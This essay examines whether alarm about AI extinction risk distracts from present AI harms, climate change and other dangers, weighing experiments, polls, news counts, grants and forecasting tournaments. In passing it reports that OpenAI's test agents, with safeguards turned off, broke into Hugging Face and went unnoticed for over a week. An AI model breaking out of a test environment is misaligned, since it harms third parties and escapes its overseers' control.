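In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his wife and daughters for a theft he hadn't committed. Facial recognition software had matched his driving licence photo to a blurry image of the thief. *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, a Scientific American article by Alex Hanna of the Distributed AI Research Institute and the linguist Emily Bender, puts wrongful arrests first on its list of existing dangers. It also lists deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and management software that cheats workers of their wages. Hanna and Bender say employers lay people off and then rehire them at lower pay to correct an AI system's mistakes. They call the idea of rogue machines destroying humanity a "fantasy", and accuse company laboratories of publishing junk science that directs regulators'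 attention to imaginary problems.

Timnit Gebru founded that institute after leaving Google in 2020 in a dispute over a paper she had written with Bender and others on the dangers of large language models. According to Fakti's *AI Should Not Be Reduced to a National Security Issue*, she told CNN that talk of hypothetical machines draws attention away from algorithmic discrimination, opaque decisions and the power of a few companies. In June 2023 an editorial in *Nature* also called on people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", as quoted in Price and Connelly's reply, *Nature and the Machines* (2023). Brent Mittelstadt and Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute wrote that a focus on imagined long-term risks does a disservice to the people AI is already hurting.

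In the magazine *Noema* in 2023, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two other AI researchers explained how one concern could crowd out another. A legislature passes only so many laws a year, academics can't study every risk at once, and people tend to focus on what others are focusing on. Rules meant for a superintelligence may also be poorly suited to present problems. For example, a government afraid of an uncontrollable AI might restrict companies from publishing their models, which could make the models harder for outsiders to inspect and help a few companies dominate the market. The four researchers object to making extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but they don't want work on it to stop.

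This version of the claim holds only if officials who stopped worrying about extinction would spend the time on wrongful arrests and wage theft, and if measures against future dangers would do little for people AI harms now. Such measures would often help those people too. For example, a law that makes companies test their models, report accidents and leave whistleblowers alone is useful against both kinds of harm. Brauner and Chan argue in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that work on AI's current problems could also help to prevent extinction.

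The present harms are well documented. Hanna and Bender's dismissal of future harms is less convincing now, because it relies on their view that language models can't reason and are like enormous Magic 8 Balls, toys that answer questions at random. GPT-6 Astra has since found unknown flaws in a hardened web browser, which a system that answered at random could not have done.

None of the present harms comes close to killing a tenth of humanity, so if risks are ranked by deaths, neglecting these harms can't be the greatest risk to civilisation. They matter more as a step towards a coup, because an autocrat would benefit from taking over a police force that already used AI to watch everybody.

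### Climate change and other dangers outside AI

Prideaux (2026), in *THE CATASTROPHE WE PREFER TO IMAGINE*, describes a meeting of her neighbours in an old shed soon after the floods in Nepal. A few had been calling people in the region and getting no answer. Others stood around a phone, excitedly discussing a meme about a 10% chance that AI will wipe out humanity within a decade. Prideaux accepts that AI is dangerous and says the risk "rolls my gut", but she asks whether people are looking at "a scarecrow while an inferno devours the field".

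She also complains of a double standard of proof, because people treat the 10% figure for AI risk as an apocalypse and the figures for climate damage as part of a debate. She traces the 10% to a 2025 survey of 272 AI experts, who judged that many kinds of AI risk had at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome before 2030. In that survey, a catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, rather than extinction. Climate change already causes losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars, and Prideaux cites an estimate of 96,893 deaths in a single year from just one of its effects.

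Her complaint about the standard is fair. A million deaths is less than an eight-hundredth of the number that defines a global catastrophe here, and a survey that set a threshold that low for climate change would have found that it had been met, at least in financial losses. However, those losses come from thousands of separate disasters, and the survey asked about single events of that size. She is only partly right about the meme. Hubinger gave a figure of more than 10% in September, and he did mean the death of all humans.

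Talk about AI may not have pushed out talk about Nepal, since the people around the phone might otherwise have been discussing football. Prideaux's version holds only if alarm about AI takes attention that climate change would otherwise get, and if that loss of attention slows the cuts in emissions. Governments were missing their climate targets for decades before ChatGPT, so alarm about AI can explain very little of the neglect so far, but it could still make things worse from now on.

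Wakefield (2026), in *Frontier Panic*, goes further than Prideaux and writes that AI has replaced climate change as the main perceived threat to the planet. But the experts surveyed for the World Economic Forum's 2026 report ranked extreme weather first among risks over the next ten years and AI fifth.

The two concerns can also lead people to the same demands. Prideaux objects to data centres because they use fossil fuel and river water, while people afraid of superintelligence object to them because companies train larger models there. A pause in construction would give both sides some of what they want.

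Of the three versions, only this one could make distraction a risk on the scale of the others, because the dangers people might neglect include nuclear war and pandemics. Richards and colleagues mention both, along with climate change and migration crises, but offer no evidence that anyone has neglected these dangers because of AI. They rely on the general point that attention is finite.

### What AI companies gain from the alarm

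Philip Ball, a British science writer, makes the third claim in a milder form than many people who share it. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, Ball (2026) says he believes Coxon and Hubinger were sincere. He cites Jack Stilgoe of University College London, who thinks that warnings of extinction may obscure real dangers such as fraud, whether or not anyone intends it. Ball suggests that the warnings also help to sell AI, since a technology that could end civilisation must be very powerful. He was harsher in October, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, where he argues that politicians and journalists have let the industry set the terms of the debate, and that the industry's leaders have encouraged a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand.

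Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), interprets warnings about AI as a claim that it deserves an enormous share of society's resources. Serazio makes a similar point about advertising in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026). Truthdig's *Discipline and Punish* (2026) describes the threat of apocalypse as a way to misdirect both opposition and regulation.

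Another, older suspicion is that regulation favours the leading AI companies. In 2023 Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, suggested that the American government should license companies to train AI models. The Conversation quoted the head of a rival company, Stability AI, who called licences "a kinda moat", meaning that they would protect the leading firms from smaller competitors. A slowdown that applies to every company also tends to keep the leader in front. In NDTV's *Extinction Not A Credible Risk*, Sara Hooker, a former Google researcher who co-founded the company Adaption, objects to the September 2026 calls to slow down on the grounds that a few large companies would dictate the pace and everyone else would have to accept it.

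This argument requires the companies to do better with the alarm than without it, even if nobody is lying, and so far the evidence is mostly against that. Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* points out that OpenAI and Anthropic need rapid growth to justify their valuations and sell shares to the public. Politicians responded to the warnings with calls for hearings and pauses, which could hurt both companies' plans, so the warnings are poor marketing. The article also notes that whistleblowers can benefit from speaking up, through podcasts, book deals and jobs with campaign groups, although this doesn't make them wrong.

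Coxon expected the suspicion and wrote in his resignation post that the post wasn't a marketing stunt. He also wrote that executives choose their words to sound sensible in the press but express fear in private. Solnit (2026), in *Yes They Want to Kill Us*, quotes the post and attributes the talk of a stunt to deep distrust of the industry. If Coxon is right about the executives, they have been playing the danger down, which is the opposite of what they would do if they were using fear to sell AI. That is one man's word, but Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* quotes Marcus, who finds Coxon's account plausible but thinks Coxon exaggerates what AI will do soon.

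Ball is more persuasive about blame. Reporters wrote that OpenAI's agents had "gone rogue" when they broke into Hugging Face. Ball cites Melanie Mitchell's reply that OpenAI had turned off the usual safeguards and accidentally left the agents a route to the internet. The outside investigators called some of the agents "recruiters" and "coordinators", as though they were employees. Brigitte Nerlich, a linguist at Nottingham University, notes that nobody used such language to describe the corporation and its duties. A company that has lost control of its own test would presumably rather people discussed the strange minds of machines than its negligence. But Ball also says that people could have switched the agents off at any time if they had been paying attention, which isn't very reassuring because OpenAI took more than a week to notice.

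### Testing the argument against 2026

Swoboda and colleagues rebuilt the distraction argument from newspaper articles and blog posts so that they could check it step by step. In their reconstruction, talk of existential risk from AI has four effects:

1. It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
2. Technology executives dominate the public debate on policy, and argue for regulating themselves.
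3. AI companies frame the debate around future risks.
4. Political leaders aim their proposals for new laws at AI that may exist later.

The argument also rests on the premise that if talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts people from the real harm AI causes today. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it occurs, whether such talk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. They conclude that the argument is largely unsupported.

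One of the seven authors, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk and published the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development. The institute has an interest in the distraction argument being wrong, which is a reason to check the replies carefully. Their evidence stops in 2024, so two more years of events can help with that.

Funding for generative AI did grow nearly eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion. Swoboda and colleagues find no evidence that talk of extinction caused this growth. They offer a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT both attracted investors and alarmed people who worry about extinction. They add that more investment could pay for work on present harms as well as future ones. That is possible, but people who invest in AI companies mostly want larger models and more customers. Their point about causes has held up better,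 since the warnings have led to calls for the companies to pause.

Swoboda and colleagues' reply to the point about executives is less convincing now than when they wrote it. They accept that executives are prominent, but point out that academics, politicians and philanthropists also signed the best-known statement on extinction risk in 2023. They think executives are prominent because they are rich and powerful, as were executives in the tobacco and energy industries, who usually played risks down. They accept that lobbying for self-regulation could distract from present harms, but argue that talk of existential risk strengthens the case for real regulation.

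On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. The Associated Press (2026) reported it under the headline *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The accord gives critics a strong example because, after weeks of headlines about extinction, the companies agreed to supervise themselves. It is voluntary and has no legal force, like the promises that companies made to Joe Biden in 2023, which Hanna and Bender called "toothless".

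The alarm probably led to the accord, but it doesn't explain why the accord is voluntary. Trump revoked Biden's order on AI on his first day back in office, and in December 2025 he told his lawyers to challenge state laws on AI. Without the alarm, he might have asked the companies for nothing. So executives did get the self-regulation that critics predicted, but the accord isn't evidence that people harmed by AI would otherwise have got a law.

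Swoboda and colleagues found little sign that companies steer the debate towards the future. When Google's Gemini produced historically inaccurate pictures in early 2024, the chief executive called them unacceptable and took the feature offline, because embarrassment hurts a brand immediately. Whistleblowers at OpenAI told the American financial regulator that the company had used restrictive agreements to stop employees from reporting safety risks, which would discourage talk of doom. Swoboda and colleagues accepted that very abstract talk about the future could cause some distraction, but thought it would be a risky tactic for companies because frightened voters would want more regulation at once.

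By September 2026 companies were talking a great deal about the future. Amodei had called for slower development, and Altman and Elon Musk had backed him. But the prediction that such talk would backfire looks right. In *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, published in the left-wing magazine *The Nation*, Futrelle (2026) wrote that the year's incidents were a reason to regulate aggressively. The debate is also hard to describe as entirely about the future, because Hugging Face's servers had already been broken into.

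As for legislators, Swoboda and colleagues point to California, where in 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. They also mention Biden's order, which dealt with bias, fraud and lost jobs. Trump has since revoked it, but he did so because he thought it held back innovation, not because he was worried about extinction.

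California has since passed laws on both kinds of harm. In September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, which requires developers of frontier models to publish how they handle catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model escapes its developer's control. Two weeks later he signed SB 243, which requires companies that offer companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who talk about suicide. Both took effect in January 2026. New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025, and its RAISE Act, which covers severe harm from frontier models, takes effect in January 2027.

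State legislators now write laws about AI disasters that haven't happened, as critics feared, but they also still write laws about present harms. Even so, California might have passed a stricter law on chatbots if nobody had been working on SB 53. Colorado passed a broad law against discrimination by AI systems in 2024 and postponed it the following year, but fear of extinction had little to do with the delay, which came after businesses complained about the burden.

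Gebru also worries about how quickly politicians respond to AI announcements. According to MDZ's *Por qué el discurso apocalíptico de la IA*, she says that they rely on company press releases instead of asking independent mathematicians what an announced advance amounts to. She says the time between an announcement and a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders keeps getting shorter, and that the resulting laws are badly written. Alarm that led to such laws would do harm even if every legislator also cared about bias.

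Swoboda and colleagues argue that the linking premise fails because concern about one risk can increase concern about others. They cite a 2023 analysis that found public interest in AI ethics had held steady or grown as talk of extinction spread. They admit there may be some trade-offs. For example, someone who wants to prevent extinction might see little point in removing racial bias from training data.

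Their reconstruction also leaves out some of what the critics believe. Richards and colleagues' argument that legislators and researchers have limited time doesn't depend on any of the four effects. And because the reconstruction's conclusion mentions only the harm AI causes today, someone could refute the whole reconstructed argument without answering Prideaux.

### A distraction can still be a real danger

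Even if the critics are right that alarm about AI draws attention from everything else, AI might still kill everyone. When Ball says that we are all going to die but not from AI, he is making a claim about how dangerous AI is, and evidence about sales pitches and news coverage can't support it. He would need to show that one of the premises of the takeover argument is false.

Price and Connelly's main objection to *Nature*, according to the abstract of *Nature and the machines*, is that the journal's editors never considered the consequences of being wrong. If the editors persuaded governments to ignore a real threat, the harm could be enormous. But people who raise the alarm can be wrong too, and someone like Robert Williams may be harmed if the police keep using bad software because legislators were occupied with a false alarm.

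Paying more attention to a real danger is not always useful. Richards and colleagues give the example of asteroids. An asteroid could end civilisation, but NASA has found nearly all nearby asteroids more than a kilometre across, and none is expected to hit the Earth in the next century. Making asteroids a global priority would therefore achieve very little.

Attention to AI can also go to the wrong part of the problem. When CNN asked Coxon how AI could lead to extinction, he pointed to the break-in at Hugging Face. Ball complains that nobody pressed Coxon on how such a break-in would lead to extinction, or seemed curious about where Hubinger's 10% came from. Even if takeover is the greatest danger, repeating that number on television protects no one, though it might help to check whether a company's test agents can reach the internet.

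## Whether attention to AI takes attention from other problems

Alarm about AI could crowd out other problems in people's minds, in the news, in legislatures or in budgets. These can change separately. For example, voters can stay worried about the climate while newspapers stop covering it. Researchers have focused much more on whether alarm about AI displaces concern about the harm AI already does than on whether it displaces concern about climate change, war or disease.

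### Worry

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people. They randomly assigned people to read five news headlines with short introductions about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms such as bias and misinformation, or its benefits. A control group read nothing. In the first experiment, people then rated what AI could do. In the second, they rated how likely various outcomes were within ten years and how much each would matter if it happened. The third experiment asked for all three ratings. Participants in the first and third experiments were American, and half of those in the second were British.

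The table shows how people who read about catastrophe differed from the control group. An asterisk marks a difference that could be due to chance after correction for the many hypotheses Hoes and Gilardi tested.

| What people rated | February 2024 (3,000 people) | May 2024 (3,000) | June 2024 (4,800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to cause a catastrophe (1 to 5) | +0.28 | not asked | +0.25 |
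| AI's ability to cause present harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 | not asked | +0.12* |
| Likelihood of present harms (1 to 10) | not asked | +0.36* | +0.07* |
| Impact of present harms (1 to 10) | not asked | −0.42* | +0.11* |

So the headlines made people think AI more capable of catastrophe and, if anything, more capable of present harms too. One result in May favoured the critics, as people who had read about catastrophe thought present harms would matter less, though the difference just missed statistical significance. It disappeared in June, when Hoes and Gilardi repeated the question with more people. In that experiment, people also considered present harms more likely than catastrophe, whichever headlines they had read.

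The participants read five headlines once, so the study can't show the effect of years of such headlines. They also rated their own concern on a scale, which let them rate every problem highly without choosing between them. Hoes and Gilardi did ask about the importance of other social issues, but their article reports only how the headlines affected attitudes to AI, so it doesn't test whether fear of AI reduces concern about climate change or war. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people talk about AI, similarly argues that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individual minds, but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

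Polls from 2026 are consistent with the experiments. Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that about eight in ten Americans think it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many want it to protect workers, and most also want it to limit environmental harm. Present worries have grown alongside the newer ones. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that the share of American workers who fear technology will make their jobs obsolete rose seven points in a year, to 27%. But neither poll required respondents to choose between problems.

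People rank AI low in surveys that compare it with other problems. For *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries in June 2025. Respondents considered AI a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment. The researchers also tested campaign messages on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about extinction did worst in every demographic group. Trippenbach and colleagues want the public to demand regulation of AI, so they had no reason to play down a message that worked. If talk of extinction rallies so few people, it is unlikely to have distracted them much from other problems, at least before the incidents of 2026.

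#### The finite pool of worry

The general idea behind the distraction claim, which psychologists call the "finite pool of worry", is that people have a limited capacity for worry, so when they worry more about one threat, they worry less about others. The idea gained some support after the 2008 recession, when people became more doubtful that climate change was real or serious.

COVID-19 was a much harder test because it frightened nearly everybody at once. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues surveyed the same 1,858 British people in April 2019 and June 2020 (*Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, 2021). On three of four measures, people considered climate change as serious as before. On the fourth, the danger to themselves and their families, concern fell by 0.1 on a five-point scale. After three months of lockdown, 55% considered climate change the bigger threat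 to the world's future, and 33% chose COVID-19.

Yet the share of British tweets that included the word "climate" fell by more than half, from 0.145% to 0.064%, while "covid" appeared in about 1.5%. *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023) found the same pattern in the United States, Italy and China. As people paid more attention to COVID-19, they paid less to climate change but didn't worry about it less. Sisco and colleagues conclude that attention may be finite even if worry isn't.

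Science Norway's *Older people are less worried about climate change than before the pandemic* reports one exception, in Norway. But most of this evidence suggests that alarm about AI could make people talk less about climate change without changing how much they fear it. That would still matter, because politicians are more likely to notice a subject that people keep bringing up.

#### Why new dangers alarm people more

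How much attention people give a danger depends on more than the number of deaths it is likely to cause. In a 1987 article in *Science*, the psychologist Paul Slovic explained that two qualities make a danger especially frightening. One is dread, strongest when people feel they have no control and the result could be a catastrophe. The other is unfamiliarity, strongest when a danger is new, invisible and poorly understood by scientists. In one study he described, students and members of a women's civic organisation ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while experts, who judged risk largely by yearly deaths, ranked it twentieth.

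James Hammitt, who directs the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, applied the same idea to AI in September 2026. "We tolerate risks that we're used to but fear the new ones," he told Broad and Metz. People fear flying more than driving, although driving is more dangerous. AI is poorly understood and seems outside our control, so Hammitt thinks it was bound to cause alarm. Climate change causes less alarm because it is decades old and comes partly from things people enjoy.

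This explains how people could become too alarmed about AI, but it can't show that they have. We know that the fear of flying is exaggerated because we have crash records covering billions of airline passengers. We have no such record for AI systems more capable than people. Some extra caution about an unfamiliar danger is also reasonable, since its worst outcomes are harder to rule out.

### News

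Novelty probably matters even more to editors, who need something new to print. In *AI coverage 1, Climate coverage 0*, Simon searched more than 1,600 English-language news outlets from January 2025 to June 2026. About 10% of stories mentioned AI, about 2% mentioned climate change, and only about 0.05% mentioned both. If the two subjects had appeared independently, about 0.2% of stories would have mentioned both, so journalists seem to cover them separately, even though data centres use a lot of electricity.

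The gap is striking, but Simon's count doesn't measure how much of the coverage was about catastrophe. A story that mentions AI may be about a new phone, a share price or a pupil who cheated on an essay. If AI has pushed climate change out of the news, people who are excited about AI may be as responsible as people who are afraid of it.

Climate coverage has fallen. The Media and Climate Change Observatory (MeCCO) at the University of Colorado Boulder tracks 131 newspapers, radio stations and television channels in 59 countries. Its *A Review of Media Coverage of Climate Change and Global Warming* (2025) records a fall of 14% in 2025, which left coverage 38% below its 2021 peak. The decline steepened in the first half of 2026, when newspaper coverage was almost 32% lower than a year earlier, according to MeCCO's *It reads like satire* (2026). Part of that drop reflects the unusually large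 number of climate stories that fires in Los Angeles and Donald Trump's return to office produced in early 2025.

The decline in climate coverage began too early for AI to have started it. Coverage was already lower in 2022 than in 2021, and OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. Coverage in *The New York Times* peaked in October 2021, with 646 articles mentioning climate change or global warming, and had fallen to 221 in January 2026, according to the environmental news site Grist. But most of the worldwide fall came after ChatGPT's release, so the dates don't rule out AI as a later cause.

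Researchers who track climate coverage mostly attribute its decline to things other than AI. In CU Boulder Today's *Climate change media coverage fell 14% in 2025*, Max Boykoff, who leads MeCCO, gives reasons including newsroom cuts, reader fatigue, reluctance to touch a politicised subject, and a Trump administration that fills limited news space with other stories. Grist adds COVID-19 and the war on Iran. CBS laid off most of its climate team in late 2025, and *The Washington Post* dismissed more than a dozen climate reporters and editors in early 2026. MeCCO's review mentions AI only in passing, as one of many things competing for attention. Still, if stories about the Trump administration can displace climate coverage because news space is limited, stories about AI can too.

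The counts also miss some stories, because MeCCO searches only for "climate change" and "global warming". James Painter, who studies climate journalism at Oxford, points out in *The worrying question about climate journalism right now* that many British articles now discuss the "net zero" target without using either phrase. He nevertheless thinks British coverage has fallen.

A disaster can still bring climate change back into the news. After the floods in Nepal in August 2026, American television networks explained the link to climate change, including CBS, which had already closed its climate unit. The New Republic's *Is Nepal a Turning Point in Climate Coverage?* contrasts this with earlier disasters, when reporters rarely mentioned climate change. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face only weeks before, so alarming news about AI didn't stop editors from covering a climate disaster.

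#### How to measure AI's effect

One news story can draw attention away from another, and people can die as a result. The economists Thomas Eisensee and David Strömberg tested for this crowding out in a 2007 study of about 5,000 natural disasters. They found that disasters during the Olympics got less news coverage, and that the American government was less likely to send relief. The Olympics don't cause earthquakes or floods, so competition for news space is the likely reason for the lower coverage.

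Researchers could use the same method for AI. They would need days when AI made headlines for reasons unrelated to the climate, as it did when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. They could then check whether climate coverage fell more in outlets that gave the AI story a lot of space than in those that gave it little, after allowing for weather, elections and layoffs. They would also have to separate AI stories about catastrophe from those about share prices, and follow the outlets for long enough to see whether editors had dropped their climate stories or only postponed them. Simon's and MeCCO's figures are only totals, so they can't be used for this.

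Such a study would also need to find out whether lost coverage changes anything. In surveys by the Yale Program on Climate Change Communication, cited by Grist, the share of Americans who said they came across global warming in the news at least once a week fell from 35% in 2022 to 17% in December 2025. The number who worry about it has barely changed, but it has fallen to 24th out of 25 issues as a priority for voters. Anthony Leiserowitz, who directs the programme, attributes the drop in priority mainly to the rise of other issues. Among liberal Democrats, he says, these are the protection of democracy, the treatment of immigrants and the disruption of government services.

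### Laws

The first big wave of alarm about AI came in spring 2023, with an open letter calling for a pause, Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google and the statement on extinction risk. Google searches for "algorithmic bias" and "AI ethics" rose that year, when any displacement of concern about present harms should have started to show. Emily Bender and Meredith Whittaker, two of the best-known critics of extinction talk, also gained Twitter followers faster than before. One statistical model of the searches, which controlled for general interest in AI, estimated that most effects of extinction talk were near zero, with a small negative effect on interest in copyright and a small positive one on interest in the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software. The model is weak evidence because other events could have affected several kinds of search at once.

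Politicians also kept working on present harms. In 2023 members of Congress introduced bills on deepfakes, workers' rights and privacy. The critics' best example was the British government's AI Safety Summit that November, where three of the four discussions about risks were about catastrophic ones. The organisers argued that countries could handle bias and job losses at home or through existing international bodies, but that catastrophic risks needed a summit.

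American states have since passed many more laws on AI. Stanford University's AI Index counted 49 in 2023 and 131 in 2024, many of them about deepfakes and other present problems. In May 2025 Trump signed the federal Take It Down Act, which bans publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. These laws suggest that the alarm did not divert much effort from present problems, though they don't show what legislators would have done without it.

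Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who expects AI to change the world slowly, once believed the distraction argument, but in 2025 he said publicly that he had been wrong. He thinks that people who worry about catastrophe and people who worry about present harms have often benefited from each other's policy work, even though they are generally unwilling to cooperate.

One British decision supports the critics. Officials had set up the AI Safety Institute largely because they feared the most capable models. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on freedom of speech or on bias, one of the harms that critics had accused officials of neglecting. Fear of catastrophe may not be the whole explanation, since governments were also becoming keener on AI's economic benefits and warier of the word "safety" at the time.

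There is less evidence that alarm about AI has affected laws on other dangers. The largest recent reversal in American climate policy was the repeal of most of Biden's 2022 climate law. Trump wanted more oil and gas drilling and has called climate change a hoax. He has also resisted calls to slow AI down, so he can hardly have neglected climate change because he feared AI.

### Money

Grants are easier to trace than attention. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, or about $114,000 a year. In August 2023, after the alarm had spread, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, or about $443,000 a year. Its support for Timnit Gebru's institute rose from about $333,000 a year to $550,000. Foundations can take months to approve a grant, so the 2023 grants might have been decided too early to reflect a change in the foundation's priorities.

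Later announcements also support this. In November 2023 ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's effects on the public, and in October 2025 ten foundations promised $500 million over five years for work on subjects such as democracy, education and jobs. The alarm may have helped these groups raise money by making AI of every kind a more urgent subject for donors.

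Funding for work on other dangers has fallen for several reasons. The MacArthur Foundation, which had supplied a large part of private funding for work on nuclear weapons, announced in 2021 that it would stop. This was a serious loss to a small field, and it came before chatbots that could write essays were widely known. In 2025 the British government decided to cut foreign aid from 0.5% to 0.3% of national income and said the savings would pay for defence. Venture capital for climate technology fell in 2023 and 2024 while investment in AI rose sharply, but investors who moved from one to the other were presumably seeking profits rather than responding to fears of extinction.

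Fear of AI has had a clearer effect on people who already specialised in preventing catastrophes. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours had long encouraged people to work on pandemics and nuclear war as well as AI, but in March 2025 it announced that it would concentrate on AI because it thought AI as capable as humans might arrive soon. A graduate who follows its advice and works on AI safety can't also spend those years improving vaccines, and a donor with a fixed budget who gives more to AI safety has less to give to other causes. Few people and little money are involved by government standards, but the fields that lose them are small too, and work on nuclear war has little of either to spare.

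This is displacement, but it is a harmful distraction only if the work on AI does less good than the work it replaced. The staff of 80,000 Hours believe it does more. Whether they are right depends on how likely an AI catastrophe is and how much their readers can do about it, neither of which can be determined by counting grants or headlines.

### What each measure supports

| Measure | Neglect of harm AI already does | Neglect of climate change, war and pandemics |
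|---|---|---|
| Worry | Evidence mostly against | Probably little effect, judging by COVID-19, but no direct test for AI |
| News | Little evidence either way | Plausible for climate change, but unproven |
| Laws | Evidence mostly against, apart from the British institute | No clear example |
| Money | Evidence mostly against | Some displacement among specialists and their donors |

The critics' best remaining argument is therefore that AI takes attention from other problems in the news and in small fields such as nuclear security. The evidence is weakest for the dangers that could kill hundreds of millions of people. Most of these are in the last column, and hardly anyone has tested whether fear of AI makes governments neglect them.

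## How likely each catastrophe is, before 2030 and before 2100

Whether 80,000 Hours was right to concentrate on AI depends partly on how likely an AI catastrophe is compared with a nuclear war or a pandemic. Most published estimates cover only one danger, and researchers define catastrophe in different ways, so their estimates are hard to compare. In its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute tried to fix this by asking the same people about several dangers, using the same definitions.

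### The 2022 tournament

The tournament ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants: 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biology and related subjects. Each person first made forecasts alone. Superforecasters and experts then discussed the questions online in separate groups, before the organisers merged the groups so that the two sides could argue. Finally, participants read another team's reasoning and could revise their forecasts again. They typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*.

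Prizes for accuracy can't reward a correct forecast of human extinction, and nobody can check a forecast about 2100 for another 74 years. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, had warned that ordinary forecasting tournaments work badly for this subject because feedback is so slow. The organisers therefore paid for accuracy only on questions that would be settled by 2030, and gave prizes for written arguments that helped other people forecast better. For later dates they used reciprocal scoring, in which each participant also guessed what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and closer guesses scored better.

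Catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, which is also this report's threshold for a global catastrophe. Extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, points out that perhaps nothing in recorded history meets this definition of catastrophe. He reckons that the Black Death and Genghis Khan's conquests each killed about a fifth of humanity, but over decades.

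The table gives the median (the middle forecast) in each group for a catastrophe.

| Danger | Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI | 30 AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Nuclear weapons | 88 superforecasters | 0.50% | 1.83% | 4% |
| Nuclear weapons | 13 nuclear experts | 1% | 3.4% | 8% |
| Engineered disease | Superforecasters | not asked | not asked | 0.8% |
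| Natural disease | Superforecasters | not asked | not asked | 1% |
| Any cause | Superforecasters | 0.85% | 3.85% | 9.05% |

The disease figures come from a separate survey after the tournament, according to Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute. The institute's funders had worried that a long discussion of engineered diseases might spread dangerous information.

Superforecasters and experts both thought a nuclear catastrophe more likely than an AI catastrophe by 2030, the superforecasters by fifty to one and the experts by about three to one. They disagreed about which was more likely by 2100. Superforecasters still put nuclear catastrophe ahead, by almost two to one, while the experts put AI catastrophe ahead, by three to two.

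The date matters so much because forecasters expected the nuclear danger to stay nearly constant and the AI danger to grow. Superforecasters and AI experts both put an eighth of the century's nuclear risk before 2030, a period that covered about a tenth of the years to 2100. Superforecasters put less than 0.5% of the century's AI risk before 2030, and AI experts put about 3% there.

Half of the time to 2030 has passed without a catastrophe. If the nuclear danger is the same every year, the superforecasters' 0.5% becomes about 0.2% for the remaining period through 2029, and the nuclear experts' 1% becomes about 0.4%. This method doesn't work for AI, because forecasters expected the danger to grow.

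The forecasts for extinction rank the dangers differently:

| Danger | Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Nuclear weapons | Superforecasters | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.074% |
| Nuclear weapons | Nuclear experts | 0.02% | 0.12% | 0.55% |

Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were ten times as likely as AI to cause human extinction by 2030, but that AI was five times as likely as nuclear weapons to do so by 2100. Their medians imply that about one in six AI catastrophes would end in extinction, compared with about one in 54 nuclear catastrophes. One possible reason is that a hostile AI might look for survivors on remote islands, whereas countries fighting a nuclear war would have no reason to.

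This also changes the ranking by expected loss. If every catastrophe short of extinction killed a tenth of the 8.2 billion people now alive, the expected loss by 2100 on the superforecasters' figures would be about 46 million lives from AI and 38 million from nuclear weapons, although they thought a nuclear catastrophe more likely. By 2030 it would be about 90,000 from AI and 4.2 million from nuclear weapons. AI's lead by 2100 depends on the assumption of a tenth, because a large nuclear war could easily kill a quarter of humanity, which would more than double the nuclear figure.

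The institute also asked participants how they would divide resources between the dangers. Hadshar reports that both groups gave AI the largest share of an extra $10,000 and of 100 new researchers. Superforecasters put nuclear risk first only once, in a survey after the tournament that asked them to divide $50 billion as if nobody were yet spending anything on preventing catastrophes. They seem to have thought that AI was the smaller danger but had received too little money, so that extra effort would do more good there.

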